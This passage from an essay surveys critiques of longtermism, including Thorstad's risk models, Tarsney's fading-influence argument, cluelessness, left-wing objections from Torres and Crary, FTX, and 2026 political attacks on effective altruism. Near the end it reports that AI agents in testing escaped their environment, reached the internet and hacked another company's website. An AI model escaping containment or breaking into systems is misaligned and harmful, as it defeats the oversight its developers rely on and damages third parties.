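The risk r cancels out, so the gain does not depend on it. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls to 18%, survival is worth 5v, and the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.1v. If r is 2%, the same proportional cut removes only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain no more than v.

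Many longtermists argue that prevention is urgent because the risk is so high. In this model, high risk doesn't strengthen their case, and it weakens the case if we measure cuts in percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%. High risk also has much the same effect as the discount rate that longtermists reject, but without assuming that later people matter less.

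In Thorstad's model, with 10 billion lives a century, cutting the risk by 10% is still worth a billion lives, so whether prevention is worthwhile depends on its cost. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would prevent one AI catastrophe in a hundred. If AI accounts for half of the total risk, that spending is worth 50 million lives, or 5 lives per $100. This is far below their main estimate of a trillion lives per $100, but still 200 times what bednets save. If pandemics account for a fifth of the risk, the $250 billion they propose spending on prevention is worth 20 million lives, but at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

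### If later centuries are worth more

The model may undervalue the future, since later centuries could hold more people with better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of a century grow with its distance from us. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%.

| Value of the Nth century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| v (no growth) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
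| N × v | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| N³ × v | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth can make prevention enormously valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Assuming that we can reduce the risk in every future century at once also does little to strengthen the case for prevention. Without growth, and with a 20% risk per century, cutting the risk in every century by 10% is worth five-ninths of v, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45v.

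A sudden jump in population would be a bigger problem for Thorstad's argument than steady growth. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the Solar System could support 10¹⁹ lives per century. Even at 20% risk per century, humanity would have an 11% chance of surviving for a thousand years. If it could reach that population by then, the expected number of lives would be about 4 × 10¹⁸, more than Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate. Thorstad's best answer, which he defends in a later paper, is that human populations do not expand to fill the available space.

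### The time of perils

The expected value of the future can be vast despite high risk now, if the risk soon falls. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century, surviving this century is worth 1,000v. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth about 20v, 200 times as much as before.

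The danger might last longer than a century. If it lasts for N centuries, and S is the value of the future once humanity is safe, the formula is:

*gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹S*

The first part is at most fv, so a large gain has to come from the second. That part shrinks quickly as N grows, because humanity must also survive all the other dangerous centuries. In this table the risk during the perils is 20% and the cut is again 10%.

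| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it only for a weekend and will have a long, happy life if they survive, so they should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever happens today, so they would do better to enjoy the time left.

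### Reasons to expect safety

**Wisdom.** Sagan thought that humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and Ord hopes that it will grow up and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk 200-fold, from 20% to 0.1%. He estimates that a government uniting the world's largest nations would serve at most 20 times as many people as each of their governments does now, so preventing extinction would be at most 20 times as important to it. This suggests that unity would not reduce the risk enough, but does not prove it, because the reduction also depends on what the government could do. Thorstad also doubts that voters would keep a government much more patient than they are.

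Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that economic growth would eventually make humanity safe. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so he expected them to move workers and research from producing goods to preventing disasters. In his model, risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, known as the environmental Kuznets curve.

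Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has two main objections. First, Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the risks that worry longtermists most come from technology, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea. Second, Aschenbrenner's result assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but every country would rather leave that expense to others, and longtermists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

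People who had settled on other planets might survive a catastrophe on Earth. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is humanity's only real prospect of long-term survival. Thorstad agrees that it would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 this century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. A few settlers on Mars would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease that could travel with them. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a spreading disaster, but humanity is millennia away from building them.

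The reason that matters most to many longtermists is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period. Bostrom has suggested that a single power with such technology could manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this reason out, saying only that the question is too large for the paper. If MacAskill is right that AI could preserve a regime indefinitely, it might preserve a safe one in the same way. Thorstad's replies therefore weaken the case for the hypothesis but do not refute it.

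Someone who maximises expected value only needs to give the hypothesis some probability, not believe it. If there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century after this century, the value of our 10% cut rises by 200v. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) cites an estimate of 10⁵² future people, and with numbers that large even a minute chance of lasting safety would decide the matter. A sceptic must then either give lasting safety an extremely low probability or refuse to let such small chances determine what to do.

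### Three mistakes in the sums

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

The first mistake concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time over a long period. Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, because the Earth could support 10¹⁶ people over the next billion years. This cut is much larger than it sounds. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, or 10 million centuries, humanity must keep the average risk below about two in a million per century, some 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now. No generation can achieve this alone or make later ones continue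 the work. If our century runs a 10% risk and the target average is one in a million, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to that.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the dangers that remain after we reduce one of them. Thorstad reworks Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk from pandemics by 1%. They assumed that preventing extinction by disease would secure a million years of human life. He adds a total risk of either 20% or 1% per century, and assumes that the programme reduces only this century's risk.

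| Chance of extinction by pandemic this century | Original cost per year of life | Total risk 20% | Total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | $0.13–$5 | $250–$1,000 | $13–$50 |
| 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18–$50 | $35,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |
| 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31–$1,600 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $3,000–$150,000 |

Global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. After Thorstad's corrections, the pandemic programme beats them only in the top row, and only if the total risk is low. But a government willing to pay $100,000 for a year of healthy life would still fund the programme in the middle row at either level of risk. The corrections therefore make prevention a worse use of charitable money than the best health programmes, but not a bad use of public money.

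The third mistake is to count how many people a planet could hold instead of how many are likely to be born. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and in most rich countries they have long had too few to replace the population. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the worldwide average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born even if nothing kills humanity off, far fewer than the 50 quadrillion MacAskill has pictured.

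Triage would change greatly on Geruso and Spears's view. Extinction today would kill 8 billion people and prevent at most 30 billion births, making it at most five times as bad as Parfit's war that kills 99% of people. Under Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, extinction is 126 trillion times as bad as that war. If Geruso and Spears are right, raising the birth rate might do more for the long-run population than preventing extinction.

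But nobody can forecast birth rates for thousands of years, and groups that have many children might come to make up most of the population. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and children often don't share their parents' taste for large families. He accepts that his argument may not apply to digital minds, which could be designed to multiply. His demographic evidence is a good reason to lower the expected size of the future, but a much weaker reason to rule out a very large one.

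### How quickly influence fades

Thorstad mainly asks how long humanity will last. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how long our actions will keep making a foreseeable difference. In Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of political experts' forecasts fell towards chance within about five years but stayed somewhat above it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead.

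Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other option is reducing existential risk, which he deliberately assumes is hard. He supposes that if humanity devoted all its labour for a thousand years to surviving that period, its chance of success would rise by one percentage point. The $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour and so raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

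Even if the money saves humanity, later events can cancel the benefit. Another catastrophe might kill everyone anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from space, so our survival would make less difference in the long run. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they occur at a constant yearly rate, r, from the year 3022. The chance that the original difference still matters t years later is e⁻ʳᵗ, which falls by the same proportion every year. The rate therefore works like a discount rate, although it reflects only the chance of such events.

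Tarsney considers two futures. In one, humanity spreads through space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people per star. In the other, it stays on Earth with about today's population. The table shows how many times as much good the $1 million does if spent on existential risk rather than public health.

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Time for influence to halve | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
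|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 years | 47 million | 0.01 |

If humanity settles space, the far future outweighs the present as long as our influence on it fades at a rate below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. A rate that low is plausible but not obvious, and Thorstad's pessimistic 20% a century is well above it. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below 0.000000012 a year, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. For an Earth-bound humanity, even if influence never faded, spending on existential risk would do only six times as much good as public health spending.

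These thresholds depend on his very low estimate of what $1 million can do. If spending that much cut the risk by one in ten billion, and the Solar System came to hold 100 times as much value as Earth does today, the threshold for a civilisation that never left the Solar System would be 0.6% a year.

Thorstad objects to the speed at which humanity fills space in the model. If settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet and then travel five light years to the next, they advance at only 0.5% of the speed of light. The rate would then have to be below 0.0000145 a year, about a tenth of Tarsney's threshold.

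In any case, Tarsney thinks it would be a mistake to use a single figure for the rate. A 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space, combined with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is then at most one in a million, is enough to make existential risk spending 47 times as good. Adding small chances of faster travel and huge digital populations raises the ratio above 100 billion.

The far future again outweighs the present, but this may be because of outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, which revives the charge of fanaticism. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal. He suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years, not billions, and that preventing extinction is usually a better bet than reforming values or institutions, because later generations can more easily undo reforms. MacAskill replies that advanced AI could make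 some reforms just as permanent.

### Decisions beyond extinction

Some longtermists apply their view well beyond preventing extinction. As Thorstad notes in *The scope of longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill suggested in 2019 that even a choice between two antimalaria programmes should depend on the programmes' effects on the far future. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has said something similar about choosing topics for dinner-table conversation.

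Thorstad thinks that long-term effects outweigh short-term ones in far fewer decisions than many longtermists think. Harris's summary of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute gives his three reasons. First, most effects do not last. Second, when effects might last, we often cannot predict whether they will be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms cancel out in expectation. Third, even if some option would greatly improve the far future, we may never think of it.

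These are good reasons to doubt the expansive longtermism that Greaves and Tarsney describe, but they are weaker objections to the minimal kind. In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a forum discussion of Thorstad's work, one contributor argues that they do not refute the case for asteroid detection. The effect of avoiding extinction lasts, its direction is fairly clear, and people already know how to look for asteroids.

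### Cluelessness

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman raised the problem of cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, and most of them lie in a future we can't foresee, it is hard to see how anyone could know which acts are right. Greaves and Mogensen have since developed the problem.

Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent, and the government might have been a bad one. Nothing makes any of these outcomes more likely than the others, so the driver can reasonably treat them as cancelling out and just drive carefully. Greaves argued in 2016 that this sort of ignorance is fairly harmless.

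The harder cases are those in which we have real but conflicting evidence. For example, a donor might be deciding whether to fund a campaign for a world government, which might prevent nuclear war or become a permanent tyranny. There are serious arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, so the donor cannot assume that they cancel out. Mogensen's version of the problem does not assume that our evidence always supports one exact probability. If the donor can say only that the chance of a good outcome is between 30% and 70%, the campaign's expected value may be neither definitely positive nor definitely negative.

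Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception because its long-run effect is unusually predictable, an argument that persuaded MacAskill. Someone reasonably confident that the future will be worth having can conclude that preventing extinction is good without knowing what that future will be like.

Thorstad thinks we may still be clueless about the value of reducing existential risk, because experts who overlooked three important considerations have probably overlooked others. This is a sensible reason not to trust the published figures. But his three corrections all make prevention less valuable without making it harmful. To leave us clueless about whether to prevent extinction at all, an overlooked consideration would have to suggest that prevention is harmful, for example because the future will contain more misery than happiness. Smaller errors could still change whether prevention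 is better than bednets.

### The paradox of doom

Thorstad asks what prevention is worth. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who accept that humanity is in danger may be less willing to pay for prevention, because fear of extinction can discourage them from investing in the future.

In their model, people face a yearly risk of dying individually and a yearly risk that everyone dies together. Selfish people discount the future for both reasons, since they may not live to enjoy it. People who care about their descendants discount less for their own deaths, because their children will benefit in their place, but they still discount fully for extinction, which would kill the children too. In a family line of constant size, the discount rate equals the extinction risk. If its members raise their estimate of that risk from 0.1% to 1% a year,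 the present value of a benefit due in 50 years falls from 95% to 61% of its full value.

Growiec and Prettner think this helps to explain why governments spend so little on pandemics, climate change and AI. They make one exception, for measures that people believe will reduce the risk of extinction. This exception is large, because everyone who proposes a preventive measure claims that it will work. The model also treats the risk as fixed, so people in the model cannot spend money to reduce it. The result is therefore better evidence that people who fear extinction will neglect schools and savings than that they will refuse to pay for protection.

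### Which doubts reach people alive now

Thorstad says his argument in *High risk, low reward* does little to challenge work that would be worth its cost for people alive today. Higher risk strengthens the case for that work, because cutting the risk by a tenth spares each person a 2% chance of death if the risk is 20%, but only a 0.2% chance if it is 2%. Other remaining dangers hardly affect the value of a life already under way. Someone with 40 years left loses less than two of them, on average, to a background risk of 20% per century. Shulman and Thornley's calculation does not depend on falling birth rates, the speed of space settlement or what happens after the year 3022.

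Cluelessness about long-run effects is also irrelevant to triage for the present, but only because such triage leaves those effects out. Someone who cares about all the consequences of an act may be as clueless about the long-run effects of bednets as about those of a pandemic programme.

Doubts about the risk estimates, and about whether preventive measures work, apply to both the longtermist argument and the argument from present people. If AI safety research does not make AI safer, or a defensive technology creates a new danger, the living lose their protection along with everyone who might come later. The argument from present people has less room for such errors because it cannot multiply a tiny effect by trillions of future lives.

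## The objection that longtermism neglects people alive now

Thorstad and Tarsney accept the longtermists' concern for future people but dispute their calculations. Other critics, mostly on the left, object to the effects on people alive now when rich donors and governments act on such calculations. They say longtermists abandon people in need, ignore unjust institutions, serve the interests of technology billionaires and distract attention from the harm AI already does. In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking many of the same people for nearly the opposite reason, that they worry too much about AI.

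### "A small misstep for mankind"

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made one of the best-known versions of this objection in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). The essay starts from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk, that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it set off runaway warming. Torres agrees that runaway warming is unlikely but is appalled that anyone should find this reassuring, since ordinary warming may displace 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050 and leave the people of the Maldives without a homeland.

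Torres traces the attitude to Bostrom, who called even the worst disasters in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom also described a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In another essay, excerpted in The Living Library's *Against longtermism*, Torres infers that if future disasters on this scale are ripples too, "we ought not to worry much about them".

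Bostrom did not draw that conclusion. Right after the line about the massacre, he wrote that perhaps we should view both a collapse and an existential catastrophe "as unimaginably bad outcomes". A longtermist can think a death in a flood is just as bad as Torres does. The problem arises when preventing floods competes for money with preventing extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion future people, saving a billion people from certain death is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. On their main estimate, it is worth as much as cutting that risk by a ten-trillionth of a percentage point.

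Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other adds a millionth of a percentage point to the chance that 100 trillion future people will exist. On the restricted estimate the buttons are equally good, so the two philosophers would have to toss a coin. Most people would save the million without hesitating. If the second button works by lowering the risk of extinction, it saves about 80 living people in expectation, and the rest of its value depends on people who may never exist.

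Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, replies that longtermists need not argue this way, because the probabilities are not so small. He cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, and thinks that good policies, such as strong arms control, might reduce the risk by 1% to 10%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, removing a hundredth of that risk saves about 13 million living people in expectation, far more than the million in Torres's example. The reply is good if the risk is that high and the policies work that well, but a longtermist who has to rely on much smaller probabilities still faces the choice between the two buttons.

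Torres also quotes the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw grants to longtermist research. Beckstead wrote that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country seemed "substantially more important than saving a life in a poor country". He reasoned that rich countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so saving lives there may have larger ripple effects. Torres argues that this reasoning supports white supremacy, in the academic sense of a social system that preserves white people's privileges.

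The philosopher Alice Crary is nearly as hostile in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), but she records that Beckstead has since added a note to the thesis. In it he denies that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable, and says that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. It also costs far less to save a life in a poor country, so other things are seldom equal. Belfield adds that "white supremacy" is an odd name for a movement that speaks for future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves.

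But neither reply changes the reasoning in the thesis. If a person's indirect effects on the far future determine the value of saving them, the poor come first only while they are cheap to save. Someone who thinks that need itself gives people a claim to help will reject this way of choosing whom to save, whichever country it favours.

### When the future wins every time

On Greaves and MacAskill's main figures, spending on asteroids, pandemics or AI does far more good than spending on bednets. One gift to asteroid detection may make no noticeable difference to the poor. But in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, the philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer argues that if donors and governments made the same choice every time, money would gradually move away from people in poor countries, until the world's rich had in effect abandoned them. She calls this the Far-Future Priority Objection.

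Longtermists usually answer that they would not seriously harm people alive today. Hupfer compares their position to a law that does not mention a minority but steadily diverts resources away from it. Ten years later the minority is much worse off, and she thinks we could reasonably say the law has seriously harmed it. This puts longtermists in a dilemma. If their ban on serious harm is absolute, they cannot keep putting the future first, which undermines longtermism altogether. If high enough stakes can override the ban, they always will, because trillions of lives are at stake.

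The dilemma works only if withholding help can count as harm. In Hupfer's example, the resources would previously have gone to the minority, whose members presumably had a right to fair treatment under the law. A donor who has never bought a bednet does not obviously harm a child by giving to AI safety instead. Greaves and MacAskill can therefore keep an absolute ban on the worst harms and still recommend sending every donation to the far future. But most of Hupfer's worry remains, because such a ban does not entitle anyone to help.

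Longtermist spending should become less effective as it grows, and at some point bednets would again be the better buy. That point could be a long way off, since spending on AI safety would have to become 4,000 times less effective on the restricted estimate, and spending on pandemics 8 billion times less effective on the main estimate.

Weak longtermists have an easier answer. They claim only that the far future deserves a substantial share of our resources, so they can also believe that the rich owe a fixed part of their income to the poor. Hupfer's argument is much less damaging to people who hold both views, because it applies to those who want to do the most good with every unit of resources. Still, weak longtermism itself does not specify how large the poor's share should be or protect it when the stakes rise. That protection has to come from another moral principle. Hupfer considers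 several candidates and concludes that longtermists cannot adopt any of them without giving up basic parts of their theory.

Crary distrusts the distinction between weak and strong longtermism and criticizes both. She points out that MacAskill defends the weaker view in his popular book and the stronger one in his academic work. MacAskill replies that both views would lead to much the same actions, but this will not reassure critics who object to those actions.

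Longtermists can also reply that preventing catastrophes helps the poor. Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come from famine, and people who already spend much of their income on food would be among the first to starve. In a severe pandemic, people without hospitals or savings would suffer most. This reply is correct, and it shows that Hupfer's contrast between the far future and the present poor is too sharp. But preventing catastrophes does little for a child who catches malaria this year, and some projects longtermists want to fund, such as sealed refuges, would protect only a few trained residents.

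Many of the people involved also give directly to the poor. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, which Singer cites in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, 61% would have put the movement's resources into relieving present human and animal suffering, and 35% into longtermist causes. This is good evidence that the movement has not abandoned people alive now, but weaker evidence about longtermism, because many respondents presumably support global health for reasons unrelated to the far future.

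### Injustice that the sums leave out

Hupfer objects to the result of the calculation, whereas Crary thinks that even a calculation favouring the poor would miss what is wrong with their situation. Crary first made this argument against effective altruism, in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), and later extended it to longtermism.

To compare the well-being of people in different countries and centuries, longtermists have to view everyone from a detached position, which utilitarians have called "the point of view of the universe". Crary thinks some of the worst wrongs are invisible from there. An outside observer can see that the members of an Indigenous community are poor and ill. To see that other people have wronged them, the observer needs to know who took their land, how the law allowed it, and which institutions keep the arrangement going. Without that history, the observer may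 see a case for clinics but not for reparations. Crary concludes that people who rely on this method will keep treating the symptoms and leave the causes alone.

Crary offers practical evidence from animal charities, which effective altruists rate by how much they achieve per dollar. She says these ratings have elevated some groups, partly defunded others, and pushed still others to change their missions to suit the measurements. She finds the same bias in what Ord and MacAskill write about climate change. Both discuss clean energy and geoengineering, and MacAskill also supports international agreements to cut emissions. In her view, all these remedies would leave the present economic system intact. MacAskill says that solving the problem requires "companies like Shell to go out of business", but he recommends donating to effective non-profits. Crary calls his talk of systemic change "empty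 rhetoric". That seems too harsh, since a donor who helped to close Shell would have changed part of the economic system.

The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer argue that nothing in principle prevents effective altruists from evaluating social movements, or from using the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory. Crary answers that effective altruists cannot do this properly while they keep their detached standpoint. But a person who adds up consequences can also read history, and will estimate the consequences badly without it. Her argument shows that calculation is not enough by itself, but not that someone with the right historical knowledge should refuse to calculate.

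In *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), Schmidt and Barrett explore "institutional longtermism", the view that we should give significant weight to very long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. They suggest that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. This answers the charge that longtermists have to take existing institutions for granted, but not Crary's point about justice. Someone who evaluates institutions only by their effects will support reparations only if the effects are good, whereas people whose land was stolen may think they are owed something even if repaying them does nothing for the distant future.

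The complaint that the method favours whatever is easy to measure applies more to bednets than to longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill relied on a guess about what spending on AI safety would achieve, and anyone willing to do that could also guess about land reform or trade unions. If longtermists rarely do so, the reason may be their interests and training more than the method.

Singer, whose writing on poverty inspired the effective altruists, also doubts that existential risk deserves so much emphasis. He argues that if this is a decisive moment in history, helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to improve the future as anything else, and that if it isn't, we will still have done good. Crary rejects this solution too, because it relies on the same detached method.

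Some critics dislike ranking good causes at all. In an article on the dispute with the White House, The New Republic imagines a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find work. An effective altruist might object that the same money would buy enough bednets to save up to eight children. The magazine treats this as an example of the reasoning going wrong. But the effective altruist's choice would shift help from people in a rich country to some of the poorest people in the world, so the example points in the opposite direction from Hupfer's objection.

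### Who pays, and who decides

Longtermists have had very rich admirers, including Elon Musk, who called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy". *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, The New Republic's review of the book, argues that the movement matters mainly because of the "billionaire politics" it would impose on everyone else.

In *Long-termism* (2022), an article for the Carnegie Council, Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach explain what billionaires might gain from longtermism. They imagine an investor in a technology that could do various kinds of harm now and might one day wipe out humanity. The investor fears that governments will notice the present harms and regulate the product. One way to prevent this is to fund thinkers who concentrate on extinction, so that the public believes someone is dealing with the biggest threat. Kaspersen and Wallach say it is no coincidence that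 institutes studying the existential risks of AI get much of their money from people building AI. They do not accuse the philosophers of bad faith, but they call longtermism a Trojan horse.

Crary adds a history of the idea in her April 2026 talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*. Before Bostrom wrote about existential risk, he belonged to an email list of transhumanists, who want to use technology to make people far more intelligent and long-lived. She argues that he turned their hopes into respectable academic philosophy, and that Ord and MacAskill then wrote popular books that left transhumanism out. In a related argument, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru blame the race to build artificial general intelligence on a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they call by the acronym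 TESCREAL.

An argument can be sound even if it grew out of disreputable ideas. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to one of Torres's essays, objects that Torres confuses longtermism with one kind of technological utopianism, but admits that some early longtermists overemphasized that utopianism. Belfield makes the same distinction. Bostrom builds technological maturity into his definition of existential catastrophe, whereas Ord leaves open how people should use humanity's potential. Ord proposes that humanity decide this in a "Long Reflection", and on Belfield's reading it could decide to stay on Earth and remain human forever.

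Crary strays furthest from the texts when she says that longtermism presents building artificial general intelligence as humanity's most important philanthropic project. Greaves and MacAskill recommend spending on AI safety, which is meant to stop such a system from causing a catastrophe. Kaspersen and Wallach themselves quote MacAskill suggesting that the world might want to regulate or slow down certain areas of AI. Yet Crary's description is closer to what some effective altruists have done. They helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they wanted people who understood the dangers to be in control, but by creating more laboratories they probably sped up the race to build artificial general intelligence.

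Even if every donor had good motives, someone would still have to decide how much the present should sacrifice, and for which future. Kaspersen and Wallach ask who gets to make that decision. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp similarly argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group of researchers should not define humanity's risks or choose its goals. Crary adds that charities' tax exemptions cost the treasury large sums that voters could otherwise have decided how to spend. A foundation's spending is therefore partly public spending that voters do not control.

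Longtermists have largely accepted the point about representation. In the discussion below Belfield's reply, a co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk agrees that people from one background should not plan the long-term future by themselves, though he thinks Torres's hostility makes the problem harder to fix. Shulman and Thornley's proposal to accept the limits of cost-benefit analysis would restrain governments, but not private donors. Future generations cannot vote, so a purely democratic procedure represents them only through people who choose to speak for them. This is a reason to have advocates for the future, but it does not explain why those advocates should answer mainly to a few billionaires.

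The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed how harmful this dependence could be. MacAskill had met its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in 2012 and encouraged him to earn a fortune to give away. He later advised FTX's charitable fund, which, according to Crary, committed about $36 million to organisations MacAskill was affiliated with. Bankman-Fried turned out to be a fraud and is serving a 25-year sentence, as Torres (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*.

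Torres had argued in Salon (2022) that longtermism could "justify" much worse than fraud. It could appear to do so to someone who maximises expected value, believes trillions of lives are at stake and accepts no moral limits. Greaves and MacAskill accept limits, and one man's crimes cannot show what most longtermists would do. The affair is better evidence of poor oversight, since some effective altruists had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's conduct as early as 2018. Crary considers the fraud secondary, because she thinks the movement would be just as corrupt if all its donors obeyed the law.

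### The harm AI does now

Crary distinguishes AI safety, which she takes to concern only the danger of a future AI escaping human control, from AI ethics, which deals with harms that have already begun. Her list includes biased algorithms, loss of privacy, fake news, hate speech, exploited workers, damage from extracting raw materials, and heavy energy use. She also thinks AI is weakening democracy, because officials who hand decisions to machines lose their skills and citizens have fewer occasions to deal with one another. In her view, a company cannot excuse what it does to people today by estimating how happy digital minds might be one day.

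She says that people who fear extinction often try to block other kinds of AI regulation. Her evidence in the talk is a remark that racial justice and related problems are less "existentially serious" than machines taking over. But a person can rank one problem below another without opposing laws against it. Kaspersen and Wallach complain more narrowly that researchers find it hard, if not impossible, to get money for studying AI applications that are profitable now but harm society.

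*Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking* answers that every priority distracts from others, and that people who focus on the short term likewise neglect the long term. This is correct, but it only shows that we have to choose and gives no reason to choose the future.

The reply also assumes that every problem competes for the same charitable budget. A woman who is refused a loan because of a biased algorithm has a complaint against the lender, and a worker cheated of wages for labelling data has one against the employer. The remedy is for a court or regulator to make the company pay, which doesn't require any donor to give up a pandemic project. Regulators have limited time, though, and politicians can pass only so many laws. Researchers have to test whether warnings about extinction actually draw attention away from present harms.

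Another reason Crary puts present harms first is that she doubts AI companies are anywhere near building a general intelligence. She argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could improve themselves explosively only if they had agency, which she defines as the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. She sees no reason to expect them to develop this ability.

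Singer recounts that in July 2026, three months after Crary's talk, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's website. Even if these systems lacked agency in her sense, as Crary could say, they evidently did not need it to break into a computer, and a more capable system might not need it to do something much worse.

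A dispute earlier that year also shows that people concerned about extreme dangers can be concerned about present ones too. In February Anthropic, whose early staff and funders had close ties to effective altruism, refused to let the US government use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human intervention. Surveillance is one of the dangers that critics accuse longtermists of overlooking. The refusal angered the Pentagon, which had further reasons to attack effective altruists by the autumn.

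### The attack from the other side

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that people could learn to control AI, and several other industry leaders broadly agreed. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, and that within days the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could handicap the United States.

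The campaign continued into November, when a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to effective altruists' concern for animals, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that global health has received much more money for many years.

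Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report two reasons for the administration's hostility. It fears losing ground to China, and it worries that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies have been holding up. They also cite a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Longtermist philosophers can't have persuaded more than a small fraction of that 63%.

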